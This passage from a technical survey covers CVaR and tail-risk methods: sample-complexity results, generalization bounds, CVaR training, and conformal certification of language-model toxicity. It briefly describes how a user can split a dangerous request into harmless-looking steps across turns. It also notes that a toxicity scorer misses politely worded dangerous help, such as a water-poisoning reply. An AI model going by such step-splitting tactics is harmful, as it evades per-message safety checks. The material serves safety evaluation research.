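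The factor 1/α^(H−1) arises because iterated CVaR can multiply the probability of each of the H − 1 transitions by 1/α. With α = 0.01 and H = 5, a state reached only when a worst-1% transition occurs four times in a row can determine the value of the whole episode. The learner reaches that state once in 10⁸ episodes on average, and it learns about the actions available there only on those visits.

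Du and colleagues show that the worst case is unavoidable by constructing problems in which every method needs at least on the order of A/(α^(H−1)ε²) episodes. The corresponding factor in the regret is the square root, 1/√(α^(H−1)), which is 10,000 for α = 0.01 and H = 5, compared with 10 for static CVaR.

The limit 1/p helps in environments without very rare states. If every state that a policy can reach has a probability of at least 0.001, the factor is at most 1,000, no matter how small α is. Du and colleagues show that this factor is also necessary in general.

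A simulator removes the exponential factor if it can start from any state, because the learner no longer has to wait for rare states to occur. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study this case for endless episodes in which a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks the weight of later losses. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or ten steps for γ = 0.9. They show that a sample of order

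SA/(α²(1 − γ)⁴ε²)

is enough and that every method needs at least order

(1 − γα)SA/(α(1 − γ)⁴ε²),

again ignoring logarithms. The two agree if α is a fixed constant, but differ by a factor of 1/α when α is small. With S = 10, A = 5, γ = 0.9, α = 0.01 and ε = 1, they come to about five billion and 50 million simulated transitions. If α is at least γ, the requirement is the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning.

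### Which risk measures can be learned at all

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use the same kind of simulator to study the whole OCE family, applied step by step. They find that an OCE is learnable exactly when its function φ is finite everywhere, apart from some choices of φ that only reproduce the ordinary mean. CVaR, entropic risk and mean-variance are therefore learnable, but the worst possible loss is not, because its φ is infinite for every positive excess.

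The impossibility proof uses a transition that leads to a bad state with a tiny probability q. The bad state shifts the worst-case value by a fixed amount however small q is, but a sample of any given size will almost certainly miss that state if q is small enough. The same argument rules out learning when the measure applies once to the total loss.

Du et al. and Deng et al. nevertheless give guarantees for minimizing the worst possible loss. The results are compatible because the guarantees depend on the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min. Deng et al. need a sample of order SA/p_min, which is finite for any one environment but unbounded across environments.

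A learnable risk objective can still require many samples. For entropic risk with parameter β and discount factor γ, Mortensen and Talebi's sample-complexity bound contains the factor (e^(β/(1−γ)) − 1)², which is about 485 million for β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

For CVaR, they claim that every method needs a sample of at least order SA/(α²(1 − γ)²ε²), and that 1/α² is the correct dependence on α. This can't be right for small α, because the better rate for bounded losses leads to a sufficient sample that grows only as 1/α. Let V* be the value function of the best policy, which doesn't depend on the sample and is at most 1/(1 − γ). With N simulated transitions for each state and action, the empirical CVaR of V* at the next state has an error of order 1/((1 − γ)√(αN)). Carrying this error through all later steps multiplies it by at most 1/(1 − γ), and choosing actions by the resulting estimates multiplies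 it by at most another 2/(1 − γ). A total of order

SA/(α(1 − γ)⁶ε²)

is therefore enough, ignoring logarithms. For fixed γ, the correct dependence is 1/α, as in the lower bound of Deng and colleagues. Mortensen and Talebi's formula contains the factor 1 − α². Replacing it with α(1 − α), the variance of a yes/no loss with failure rate α, would also give 1/α.

Xu and colleagues prove regret bounds for OCEs applied at every step, without requiring a simulator. Their algorithm's exploration bonus is proportional to φ at the largest loss that can still occur, which for CVaR means proportional to 1/α. A more risk-averse objective therefore makes the learner try unfamiliar actions more readily, even though their tails are the most uncertain. Entropic risk is special in this family because it gives the same result whether applied at every step or once to the total loss, so it avoids the time inconsistency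 of static CVaR.

### Large policies

These results are tabular, meaning the learner keeps separate counts for every state and action. Their bounds are useless when S is enormous. For a language model that chooses one token at a time, the state is the text so far. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts, and almost none of them will occur twice in training.

Bounds for large state spaces need structural assumptions that let the learner generalize across states. Wang and colleagues expect their techniques to extend to transition probabilities that are linear in known features, but consider nonlinear models a challenge. Deng and colleagues cite later work on static CVaR in low-rank MDPs and on iterated CVaR with function approximation. Neural networks trained by gradient descent don't generally satisfy these assumptions, so this theory gives no regret guarantee for risk-averse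 fine-tuning of language models.

A developer can still freeze a trained policy and certify its static CVaR on new episodes, because the certificates for fixed models don't depend on the number of states or on how the developer trained the policy.

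## Training experiments: how large the bounds are and whether CVaR training lowers tail loss

Researchers have computed tail-risk bounds for a few trained models and have compared training on CVaR with training on the average loss. Most of the computed bounds for the worst 1% of cases are vacuous. In image classification, CVaR training can produce a higher tail loss on new data than training on the average loss.

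### Certificates for small networks

Atbir and colleagues ran their self-bounding algorithm on 19 public datasets of 215 to 20,000 cases each. The networks had up to two hidden layers of 128 units. The loss was cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label), capped and rescaled to between 0 and 1. They trained at six tail levels from α = 0.01 to α = 0.9, computed the bounds at 95% confidence, and repeated each run on three random splits.

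The paper uses a fifth of each dataset for testing and half of the rest to train the prior, which leaves only 40% of the cases for computing the certificate. It shows the resulting bounds only in charts, but its formulas give each certificate's smallest possible margin, which occurs when the log-ratio ln⁺(Q(h)/P(h)) is zero. The table lists these margins for the four datasets with the rarest classes. A margin of 1 or more makes the certificate vacuous regardless of the measured risk.

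| Dataset | Cases used for the bound | Single cases, α = 0.01 | Single cases, α = 0.1 | Classes, α = 0.01 | Classes, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 250 | 13.0 | 1.30 | 2.56 | 0.81 |
| Oilspill | 375 | 10.6 | 1.06 | 1.68 | 0.53 |
| Pageblocks | 2,189 | 4.4 | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| Mammography | 4,473 | 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

These margins follow the paper's appendix, which splits δ among all 60 candidate priors, so choosing the prior on the data used for the bound doesn't invalidate the certificates.

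At α = 0.01, the bound for single cases is vacuous on all 19 datasets. Its margin falls below 1 only with more than 42,000 cases, and the largest dataset has 8,000. Atbir and colleagues report that this bound is generally smaller than that of Mhammedi and colleagues, but at α = 0.01 both exceed 1 on the four datasets in the table. The bound for classes is better because it covers a few ordinary averages, but at α = 0.01 it is still informative only for Mammography.

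A developer can't use the bound to choose α, because the bound is always smallest at the largest α. In 68 of 76 comparisons by Atbir and colleagues, the α with the smallest bound did not give the best F-score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for rare classes.

On the four datasets in the table, training on CVaR over classes gave better F-scores than training on CVaR over single cases. Minimizing the bound can't explain much of this difference, since the second stage of training barely changes the model, so it must come mainly from how the prior was trained. The experiment didn't include a network trained on the average loss, so it doesn't show whether CVaR training lowers tail loss.

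### Bounds based on what the predictions reveal

Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, bound the gap between training and validation CVaR by how much the model's predictions reveal about its training data. Draw 2n cases, arrange them in n pairs, and flip a coin for each pair to decide which case goes into the training sample. The other cases form the validation sample. Let I be the mutual information between the coin flips and the trained model's predictions on all 2n cases, given the cases themselves. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected difference between validation and training CVaR is at most

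min{ 1/(α√n), 2/√(αn) } · √(2I).

If the predictions are independent of the coin flips, I is zero and the two samples are interchangeable, so the expected difference is also zero. Otherwise, the Donsker-Varadhan formula uses I to bound how far the expected difference can be from zero. The coefficient 1/(α√n) arises because replacing one case changes the empirical CVaR by at most 1/(αn). The other coefficient uses the Euclidean length of the vector of worst-case weights, which is at most 1/√(αn). This second coefficient is the smaller of the two when α is below 1/4.

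The information I can be as large as n ln 2, when the predictions reveal every coin flip, and the bound then exceeds 1 for every α. For the bound to reach 0.1 at α = 0.05, the average pair can contribute at most about 0.00006 to I, or 1/11,000 of the information in a coin flip. A network that memorizes its training data is unlikely to come close to a value that low.

Futami and Fujisawa evaluated the bound for a logistic regression model with eight parameters, which they fitted to the Flights200K dataset by ordinary training. They added Gaussian noise to the fitted parameters, which makes the information easy to calculate. The loss was the squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, and n ranged from 512 to 32,768. Their tail levels correspond to α = 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05.

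The bound exceeded the measured gap in every setting, and both shrank as n grew. Because all four tail levels share the same information estimate, the bound at α = 0.05 is about 7.2 times the bound at α = 0.8. The measured gap did not grow consistently as the tail narrowed.

One likely reason is that losses within a narrow tail can be very similar. If the worst 5% of losses all lie between 0.6 and 0.8 in both samples, the two CVaRs can't differ by more than 0.2, however small the tail is. With a yes/no loss and a failure rate above α, both CVaRs equal 1, so there is no gap. The bound has to cover losses that vary much more within the tail.

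Doubling the noise lowered the bound but raised the gap in many settings. When refitting without one case moves the parameters only slightly compared with the noise, the bound is roughly inversely proportional to the noise level. The developer could therefore make the bound as small as desired by adding noise, but the predictions would get worse. A small bound on the gap does not show whether the CVaR itself is low.

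The result also doesn't certify the true CVaR of a single trained model, because it bounds an average over many training runs and compares one sample with another. To bound the average absolute difference, Futami and Fujisawa add ln 2 to I. With n = 32,768 and α = 0.05, this bound is at least 0.058 even when I is zero. The simplest way to turn it into a statement with 95% confidence is Markov's inequality, which multiplies it by 20 and makes it vacuous. A bound on the true CVaR must also allow for the validation CVaR being slightly too low on average.

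Futami and Fujisawa also trained a larger model, a vision transformer, to recognize blond hair in photographs from the CelebA dataset. They measured CVaR only at α = 0.8, where it can be at most 1.25 times the mean. Estimating the information took 420 training runs for each of six sample sizes, and each estimate used 14 runs. The resulting number was far above the measured gap at every sample size. It also isn't a valid bound, because small-sample estimates of information can be biased and averaging them adds further error.

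### CVaR training on images

Lee and colleagues compared CVaR training with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet18 network for 100 epochs with batches of 100 images and averaged the results over ten runs. In CVaR training, each update used only the fraction α of the batch with the largest losses, with α set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

After about 40 epochs, the networks trained on CVaR had a higher CVaR on test images than those trained on the average loss. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overtraining. The bias from computing CVaR on batches is too small at these tail levels to be a convincing explanation. For example, if losses followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average batch CVaR at α = 0.2 would be 2.59, and the true CVaR 2.61.

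They also tried minimizing the mean loss plus λ times the standard deviation of the losses in the batch. This is a reasonable substitute for CVaR because

CVaR ≤ mean + σ√((1 − α)/α).

The inequality follows from the dual form, where the worst-case weights have a variance of at most 1/α − 1. Every image in the batch contributes to the standard deviation, while batch CVaR at α = 0.2 uses only 20 images. The inequality holds with λ = 0.5 at α = 0.8 and with λ = 1 at α = 0.5. With these values of λ, the method matched or beat batch CVaR at the best epoch and had a much steadier learning curve.

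For rarer tails, a more basic problem is that many batches contain no tail cases. At α = 0.01, a batch of 100 contains no case from the worst 1% about 37% of the time, and a model trained with a fixed threshold at VaR learns nothing from that batch. When a batch does contain such a case, the factor 1/α multiplies the case's gradient by 100. Curi, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, compare this to rejection sampling, in which the learner draws many cases and discards most of them. Their algorithm instead learns which cases have high losses and samples those more often while it trains the model.

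Better sampling makes training more efficient but doesn't ensure a lower tail loss on new data. Lee and colleagues report that Curi and colleagues also found that batch CVaR, and even some more sophisticated methods, did worse than ordinary training in a number of settings. The adaptive method helped when the mix of inputs changed between training and testing. That fits the dual form of CVaR, which protects against changes in how common the training cases are.

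None of these CIFAR-10 tests concerns rare events. At α = 0.2, the tail still contains 2,000 of the 10,000 test images.

### Errors that are only right or wrong

For a yes/no loss, CVaR is min(1, p/α), where p is the error rate. Minimizing CVaR is therefore the same as minimizing the error rate, as long as some model has an error rate below α. If none does, every model has a CVaR of 1. Either way, a CVaR learner can't achieve a lower CVaR on this loss than the model with the lowest error rate. Hu and colleagues (2018) established this kind of equivalence for a wider family of robust objectives.

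In practice, networks train on cross-entropy, which does vary in severity. This can make CVaR training worse than ordinary training if the developer cares about errors. Consider two models that sort cases into two classes, where a cross-entropy above 0.69 means the model chose the wrong class:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1% of cases, each with loss 5 | 3% of cases, each with loss 0.8 |
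| Loss on other cases | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| CVaR of cross-entropy, α = 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| CVaR of errors, α = 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training selects model A, while CVaR training selects model B because it is never confidently wrong. But model B makes three times as many errors, so its CVaR is also three times as high when the loss only counts errors. Model B may be the better choice if a confident error does more harm than a hesitant one. The developer has to decide whether it does before training, because the answer determines which loss to use.

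Zhai and colleagues (2021) responded to the equivalence by using randomized ensembles in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. Such an ensemble picks one of its models at random for each input, so the loss on a case becomes the probability of an error, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If two models each fail on a different 1% of cases, choosing between them at random lowers CVaR at α = 0.01 from 1 to 0.5, as shown earlier.

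Randomization leaves the total number of failures the same but spreads them over more cases, which helps when the aim is to avoid failing the same people every time. It doesn't protect anyone if a single failure is catastrophic, because the system still fails on 1% of its outputs.

### Networks that fit every training case

A large network can often bring its loss close to zero on every training case, leaving no tail of high losses for CVaR training to reweight. Empirical CVaR is at most the mean training loss divided by α, so if the mean is 0.0001, the worst 1% of cases have an average loss of at most 0.01. Lee and colleagues note that a model that fits the training data perfectly minimizes both the mean loss and CVaR.

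The same network may still misclassify 5% of new images. The worst 5% of its losses on new data then all come from errors, but the training sample contains no errors for the CVaR objective to upweight. Reweighting can still affect which of the many perfectly fitting networks training finds, because it changes the path training takes, but the objective itself does not favor the one with the lowest tail loss on new data.

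In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for the worst of several named groups. They found that regularization, which stops the network from fitting every training case, was important for the worst group's performance on new data. Early stopping has a similar effect. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, where CVaR training fell behind only in the later epochs.

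Overfitting also weakens the certificates. If a network has near-zero loss on its training cases and high loss on many others, its predictions reveal which cases it trained on. The information I is then large, and so is Futami and Fujisawa's bound. A training CVaR near zero is therefore weak evidence of a low CVaR on new data unless the margin is also small.

A developer can instead measure CVaR on held-out data and use it to decide when to stop training. Held-out CVaR can still reveal errors after the training loss has reached zero. If the developer chooses the best of 100 epochs this way, the certificate must either use ln(100/δ) in place of ln(1/δ) or be computed on a separate test sample.

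### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning differs from image classification because the model generates its own training cases. It writes outputs to a set of prompts, a scoring model rates them, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the loss L is high for badly rated outputs, the gradient of CVaR with respect to the model's parameters is

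(1/α) · E[(L − VaR)₊ · gradient of ln π(output | prompt)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output. Only outputs with a loss above VaR contribute. With 512 outputs per batch and α = 0.01, that is about five outputs.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2024) applied CVaR to this kind of training on sentiment and toxicity tasks and reported better avoidance of toxic outputs. This is compatible with the disappointing results in classification. Toxicity scores are graded, so lowering their CVaR is a different aim from lowering the rate of failures. The model also samples new outputs throughout training, so it can't eliminate its tail by memorizing a fixed set of answers. It can still learn to behave well on the training prompts but not on new ones.

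With a scorer that outputs only yes or no, CVaR training is again equivalent to ordinary training when the failure rate p is below α, because VaR is 0 and the CVaR gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1/α. If p is above α, VaR is 1, no loss exceeds it, and the gradient is zero. A model that fails on 5% of outputs would therefore learn nothing from CVaR training at α = 0.01. A developer could start with a larger α and reduce it as the failure rate falls, but for a yes/no loss this only changes the size of the training steps.

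Risk-averse fine-tuning may also lower average quality. Outputs with losses below VaR don't contribute to the gradient, so the objective doesn't directly preserve their quality. The earlier bound on how much CVaR training can raise the mean loss is too loose to help, because even with the sharper inequality used above, it allows an increase of about ten standard deviations at α = 0.01. The developer therefore has to measure the mean loss separately.

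It takes many test outputs to show that training has reduced rare failures. Suppose fine-tuning halves a model's failure rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, which lowers its CVaR at α = 0.01 from 0.5 to 0.25. In a test of 1,000 outputs from each version, the original model would fail five times on average and the fine-tuned model 2.5 times. In about 23% of such tests, the fine-tuned model would fail at least as many times as the original.

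## Held-out tests of language models: certifying quantiles and tail averages

A developer can certify a language model without a generalization bound for its training procedure by freezing a few candidate systems, scoring their outputs on fresh data and certifying the tail of each candidate's loss. The candidates may differ in as little as their prompt or the cutoff of a filter. The certificate depends on the number of candidates, not the number of parameters. It also depends on the score, which for language models usually comes from another model.

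### Quantile Risk Control

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, bound the whole loss distribution of each candidate and derive every tail measure from that one bound. Their margin narrows in the tail, unlike the constant-width margin of the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. The method works as follows:

1. Sort the n losses, L₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ L₍ₙ₎, and let F be the true distribution function.
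2. For continuous losses, F(L₍ᵢ₎) behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the loss distribution is. Ties can only make it larger.
3. Pick a small probability s, and let bᵢ be the level that the i-th smallest uniform number falls below with probability s. Make s as large as possible while keeping the chance that any of the n numbers falls below its level at or under δ. This s depends only on n and δ.
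4. With probability at least 1 − δ, F(L₍ᵢ₎) ≥ bᵢ for every i at once.

The levels define a pessimistic loss distribution, which puts probability bᵢ − bᵢ₋₁ on L₍ᵢ₎ (with b₀ = 0) and the remaining 1 − bₙ on the largest possible loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, every quantile of this distribution is at least as large as the true one, so its VaR, its CVaR and every other weighted average of its quantiles are simultaneously upper bounds on the true values. With m candidates, the developer uses δ/m in place of δ and may then pick any candidate.

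The construction is based on a statistic that Berk and Jones proposed in 1979. Snell and colleagues add a truncated version for tail measures. It drops the conditions on the smallest losses, which don't affect the tail, and this makes the remaining conditions tighter.

Their main test uses MS-COCO, a set of photographs that may each contain several of 80 kinds of object. A network scores each kind, and the system reports every kind that scores above a threshold. The loss averages the share of objects missed and the share of absent kinds wrongly reported. The test uses 500 candidate thresholds and 500 validation images, with δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, and averages the results over 1,000 random splits.

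| Risk | Constant-width bound | Berk-Jones | Best method tested | Measured on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.142 | 0.088 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| VaR | 0.287 | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| CVaR | 0.971 | 0.453 | 0.419 | 0.207 |

For CVaR the best method is the truncated version. For the mean and VaR, methods built for that one quantity do better.

The constant-width bound on CVaR is close to 1 because its margin is 0.096 when δ/m = 0.0001 and n = 500, so it assigns the maximum loss to nearly all of the worst 10%.

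The certificate of 0.419 is still twice the measured CVaR, largely because it must allow for high losses too rare to appear in the sample. The largest uniform number falls below bₙ with probability s, which can't exceed 0.0001, so 1 − bₙ is at least 0.018. The certificate therefore assigns a loss of 1 to at least 18% of the worst 10%, which alone contributes at least 0.18 to its value. In general, 1 − bₙ is at least about ln(m/δ)/n, and the certificate is vacuous for any α below that.

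The CVaR certificates held in all 1,000 splits, although δ allows violations in 50. Splitting δ across the candidates is valid however they are related, but it makes the certificates looser than necessary when the candidates are as similar as 500 neighbouring thresholds.

The certified values depend on the risk measure used to choose the threshold as well as on the bound. With the plain Berk-Jones method, choosing the threshold by certified CVaR instead of certified mean lowered the certified CVaR from 0.472 to 0.453 and raised the certified mean from 0.088 to 0.107.

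### Choosing a prompt

How often a chatbot misbehaves can depend on its prompt, which here means a fixed instruction placed before every user query. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, apply the same bounds to a list of candidate prompts. The developer sets a limit on the risk, and the method returns every prompt whose upper bound on the risk is below that limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the returned prompts meet the limit, so the developer can use the same data to pick the most helpful one.

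In the chatbot experiment, Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, answered queries from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The Detoxify classifier scored the replies for toxicity, and a separate reward model scored them for helpfulness. The experiment used 20 prompts and 3,500 validation queries. It required, with δ = 0.05, that VaR at α = 0.075 be at most 0.05, meaning that at least 92.5% of replies had to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less.

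The prompt with the highest helpfulness score exceeded the toxicity limit on held-out queries, while the most helpful certified prompt met it. Zollo and colleagues show the reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity for each prompt. With the first prompt, that reply recommends a bomb to a user who wants to sabotage a roller coaster. With the certified prompt, the model refuses this request, and the reply at the 92.5th percentile is a harmless explanation of what a honky tonk is. These are individual replies, and the certificate doesn't guarantee a refusal, because it allows 7.5% of replies to have any toxicity score.

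Their other experiments don't certify a narrower tail. One bounds the median toxicity of replies to deliberately harmful queries, after correcting for the difference between those queries and the validation data. Others bound the mean error rate in code generation and the inequality of losses in medical summaries. For news summaries by Llama 2 7B, the typical loss was 0.80 to 0.85, where the maximum is 1, and the tail bounds were too close to 1 to be informative.

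### Calibrating an automatic scorer against human ratings

A toxicity score of 0.05 has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, therefore let the automatic score decide which replies to reject, but define the loss by human ratings. For each calibration prompt, the developer:

1. generates a set of candidate replies and has people rate all of them,
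2. keeps the replies whose automatic score is below a cutoff λ,
3. records the worst human rating among those kept, or 0 if none is left and the system declines to answer.

The recorded loss never decreases as the cutoff λ increases. The developer raises λ as long as an upper confidence bound on CVaR stays below the limit, and uses the last value that passes.

Trying many cutoffs requires no correction for multiple testing. Let λ* be the cutoff at which the true CVaR equals the limit. The procedure can go past λ* only if the confidence bound at λ* is too low, which is a single event with probability δ.

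The main version adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the empirical CVaR. Chen and colleagues' theorem for this version holds only as the sample size n goes to infinity, although they advertise finite-sample guarantees. Two alternatives, based on DKW and on Berk-Jones, are valid for every n.

Their experiment used 10,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing how readily language models produce toxic text, with 6,000 for calibration and 4,000 for testing. Llama 2 7B generated 40 replies to each prompt, and the method selected up to 32 of them. The tail levels were α = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, with δ = 0.05 and limits on CVaR from 0.15 to 0.35. Average CVaR on the test prompts stayed below the limit for all three versions. The main version came closest to the limit and so rejected the fewest replies, and its advantage grew as the tail narrowed. The DKW version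 assigns the maximum loss to 1.75% of cases. If ratings can reach 1, this makes its bound at least 0.175 at α = 0.1, so it can't meet a limit of 0.15 even by declining every prompt.

Fifteen random splits are too few to check a 95% guarantee. Even if all fifteen were independent and none broke the limit, the exact binomial upper bound on the violation rate would be 18%.

Chen and colleagues also propose deploying the system differently from how they calibrate it. If all candidates for a prompt score above the cutoff, calibration records a refusal with loss 0. In deployment, they suggest sampling replies until one is accepted. On a prompt that mostly produces toxic replies, the system would eventually return one that the scorer happened to pass. To keep the guarantee, the system has to build its candidates as it did in calibration and decline to answer when it rejects them all.

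### Smaller samples and tighter bounds

In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) seek a bound that is valid for every n but not as loose as Berk-Jones. They certify the CVaR of the next batch of test cases instead of that of the whole distribution. If calibration and test losses come from the same distribution, every ordering of the combined losses is equally likely. The calibration losses divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, so every way of distributing the test losses over these gaps is also equally likely. The method simulates many such arrangements, moves each test loss up to the top of its gap and computes CVaR. The certificate is the (1 − δ)-quantile of the results.

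They tested the new method on image and text classifiers with 200 calibration cases, batches of 500 test cases, α = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and a CVaR limit of 0.4. With the truncated Berk-Jones method, the realized CVaR was 0.32 to 0.34 away from the limit on average. The new method reduced the average gap to 0.08–0.14 and still met the limit in at least 92% of trials. On MS-COCO, the classifier could meet the limit by reporting 3.3 labels per image instead of 6.8.

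The main method of Chen and colleagues met the limit in only about 84% of trials instead of 90%. Shi and colleagues conclude that it is invalid for small samples, but most of the shortfall arises because the method bounds the CVaR of the whole distribution and doesn't allow for sampling error in the test batch. Even if its normal approximation were exact, a batch of 500 would meet the limit only about 86% of the time.

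Neither method gives a useful certificate for the worst 1% at this sample size. The worst 1% of a batch of 500 is five cases, and there is an 18% chance that at least five test losses exceed all 200 calibration losses. At 90% confidence, the bound therefore has to be the maximum possible loss.

Even an average loss can be difficult to certify for language models. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines systems that withhold low-confidence outputs, and bounds the average loss on the outputs they release. At δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality certified about 53 of 716 configurations, and the strongest of three bounds certified about 82.

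Some methods use CVaR without certifying its value. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) filters a batch of answers by how well they agree with one another, and requires the CVaR of severity among the dropped answers to exceed that among the kept ones by at least a set amount. If the required gap is 0.3, a filter passes when the CVaR is 0.9 for the dropped answers and 0.6 for the kept ones.

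### Decisions and conversations

The same approach works for systems that choose actions. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) calibrates a decision policy on held-out cases so that its CVaR is at most a chosen limit with probability 1 − δ. It uses the minimization formula, so it needs only a bound on an ordinary mean. A predictive model chooses the actions for each candidate θ. The certificate holds even if the model's predictions are wrong, because the losses of the chosen actions are measured on the held-out cases.

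*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) certifies heuristics that language models write for optimization problems, using a CVaR that compares two heuristics on the same workloads. A heuristic never falls short of another by more than it falls short of the optimum, so a small difference between the two doesn't show that either is near the optimum.

A developer testing conversations has to decide what counts as one case. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every message stays below a per-message risk threshold but the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. A user might request a dangerous procedure one harmless step at a time. A certificate for individual messages doesn't cover this failure, however small its α.

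Certificates for single turns weaken quickly over a conversation, even when one message is enough to cause the harm. If each turn is safe with probability at least p in every state the conversation can reach, then k turns are all safe with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.999, this bound is 95% after 50 turns and 61% after 500. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on the bound by grouping similar conversation states into modes and bounding safety within modes and at the transitions between them. On six language models, measured safety was above the certified level.

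A simpler option is to score each conversation as a single case. By the zero-failure rule, 2,995 independent conversations without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 0.001 per conversation, regardless of how the turns within a conversation depend on one another. At 50 turns each, that is about 150,000 turns. The product rule needs about as many turns for the same guarantee, because it must limit the failure probability to 0.00002 per turn, and it also requires that limit to hold in every state.

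### What the score misses

All these proofs concern the loss that the developer records. In the chatbot experiment, that loss was a Detoxify score of the reply without the query. Detoxify scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar language. Zollo and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a user asks how to poison a large water supply and the model politely offers to help. They don't give the reply's score, but its wording isn't abusive. A certificate on toxicity scores could therefore hold even if the model politely gives dangerous help.

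Let H be the true harm of an output and S its score, both between 0 and 1. Since H is at most S plus the amount by which the score falls short, subadditivity gives

CVaR(H) ≤ CVaR(S) + E[(H − S)₊]/α.

The factor 1/α applies to the scorer's average shortfall. Suppose 0.2% of outputs have a harm of 1 but a score of 0, and the rest are harmless and scored correctly. The scorer is 99.8% accurate and the CVaR of the scores is 0, but the CVaR of harm at α = 0.01 is 0.002/0.01 = 0.2.

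Overall agreement between scorer and raters hardly reflects errors on the few most harmful replies. If a scorer ranks 9,980 of 10,000 replies in the correct order but ranks the 20 most harmful as the least harmful, its Spearman correlation with the true ranking is still 0.988. The automatic scorers in the experiment of Chen and colleagues had correlations of 0.57 to 0.78.

Their method is less exposed to this problem because human ratings enter the loss directly. With a poor scorer, the system has to reject more replies and so takes more computation to run, but the guarantee holds for any scorer. But with 6,000 calibration prompts and up to 32 replies each, people might have to rate 192,000 replies. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using the original Detoxify model in place of human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data as the automatic scorer. The experiment therefore tests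 the statistics but not how well any scorer tracks human judgement of harm.

A developer who certifies automatic scores can check for missed harm by having people rate a random sample of outputs. If no rated output is more harmful than its score indicates, then with confidence 1 − δ the scores understate harm on average by at most about ln(1/δ) divided by the number of ratings. With 3,000 ratings and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.001, which adds 0.1 to the certificate at α = 0.01 and makes the certificate vacuous at α = 0.001. Rating only the outputs that the scorer flags would reveal false alarms but not missed harm.

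Random samples contain few of the cases that matter most. If one output in 10,000 is severely harmful, a sample of 6,000 rated outputs contains 0.6 such cases on average, and none 55% of the time.

### How rare the certified tails are

The tails in these experiments are wide. For each certificate, the table gives the largest share of cases that could have the maximum loss of 1 while the certificate still holds. For CVaR, this share is α times the certified value.

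| Experiment | Certified measure | α | Certified value | Share that may have loss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, MS-COCO | CVaR | 0.1 | 0.419 | 4.2% |
| Zollo and colleagues, chatbot | VaR | 0.075 | 0.05 | 7.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, strictest setting | CVaR | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, classifiers | CVaR | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% |

These levels suit common, individually minor problems such as rude replies or missed labels, but they are far too coarse for severe harm. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies adds at most 0.0001 to CVaR at α = 0.1, but a chatbot that gives a million replies a day would cause it ten times a day.

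The samples were large enough to bound somewhat narrower tails. With 3,500 queries and 20 prompts, the largest observed score is a valid bound on VaR down to α = 0.0017, about a fortieth of the level that Zollo and colleagues used. They leave more extreme quantiles to future work. A bound at α = 0.000001 would require about six million replies for each of the 20 prompts.

An automatic scorer could rate that many replies, but people would still have to check it for misses. To keep the correction for missed harm at 0.1 or less, they would need to rate about 30 million random replies without finding a miss. Certifying a CVaR of at most 0.1 directly from human ratings takes the same number of ratings. An automatic scorer therefore saves human ratings at this level only if the developer assumes something about the harms it misses.

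## Estimating failures rarer than the sample can show

A developer who cannot run millions of tests can still try to estimate how often rarer failures occur. An ordinary sample of n tests provides almost no information about events much rarer than 1/n, so every such estimate needs an additional assumption or method. The developer may assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest observed loss, or may make the model fail more often than it normally would and correct for the difference.

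### Extending the tail of a loss distribution

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest observations in a sample. Its standard tool for tails is the peaks-over-threshold method. The developer picks a threshold u that a fair number of losses exceed, fits a curve to the excesses L − u, and extends the curve to rarer losses. A theorem from the 1970s by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan says which curve to use. For essentially all common continuous distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

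P(L − u > y | L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

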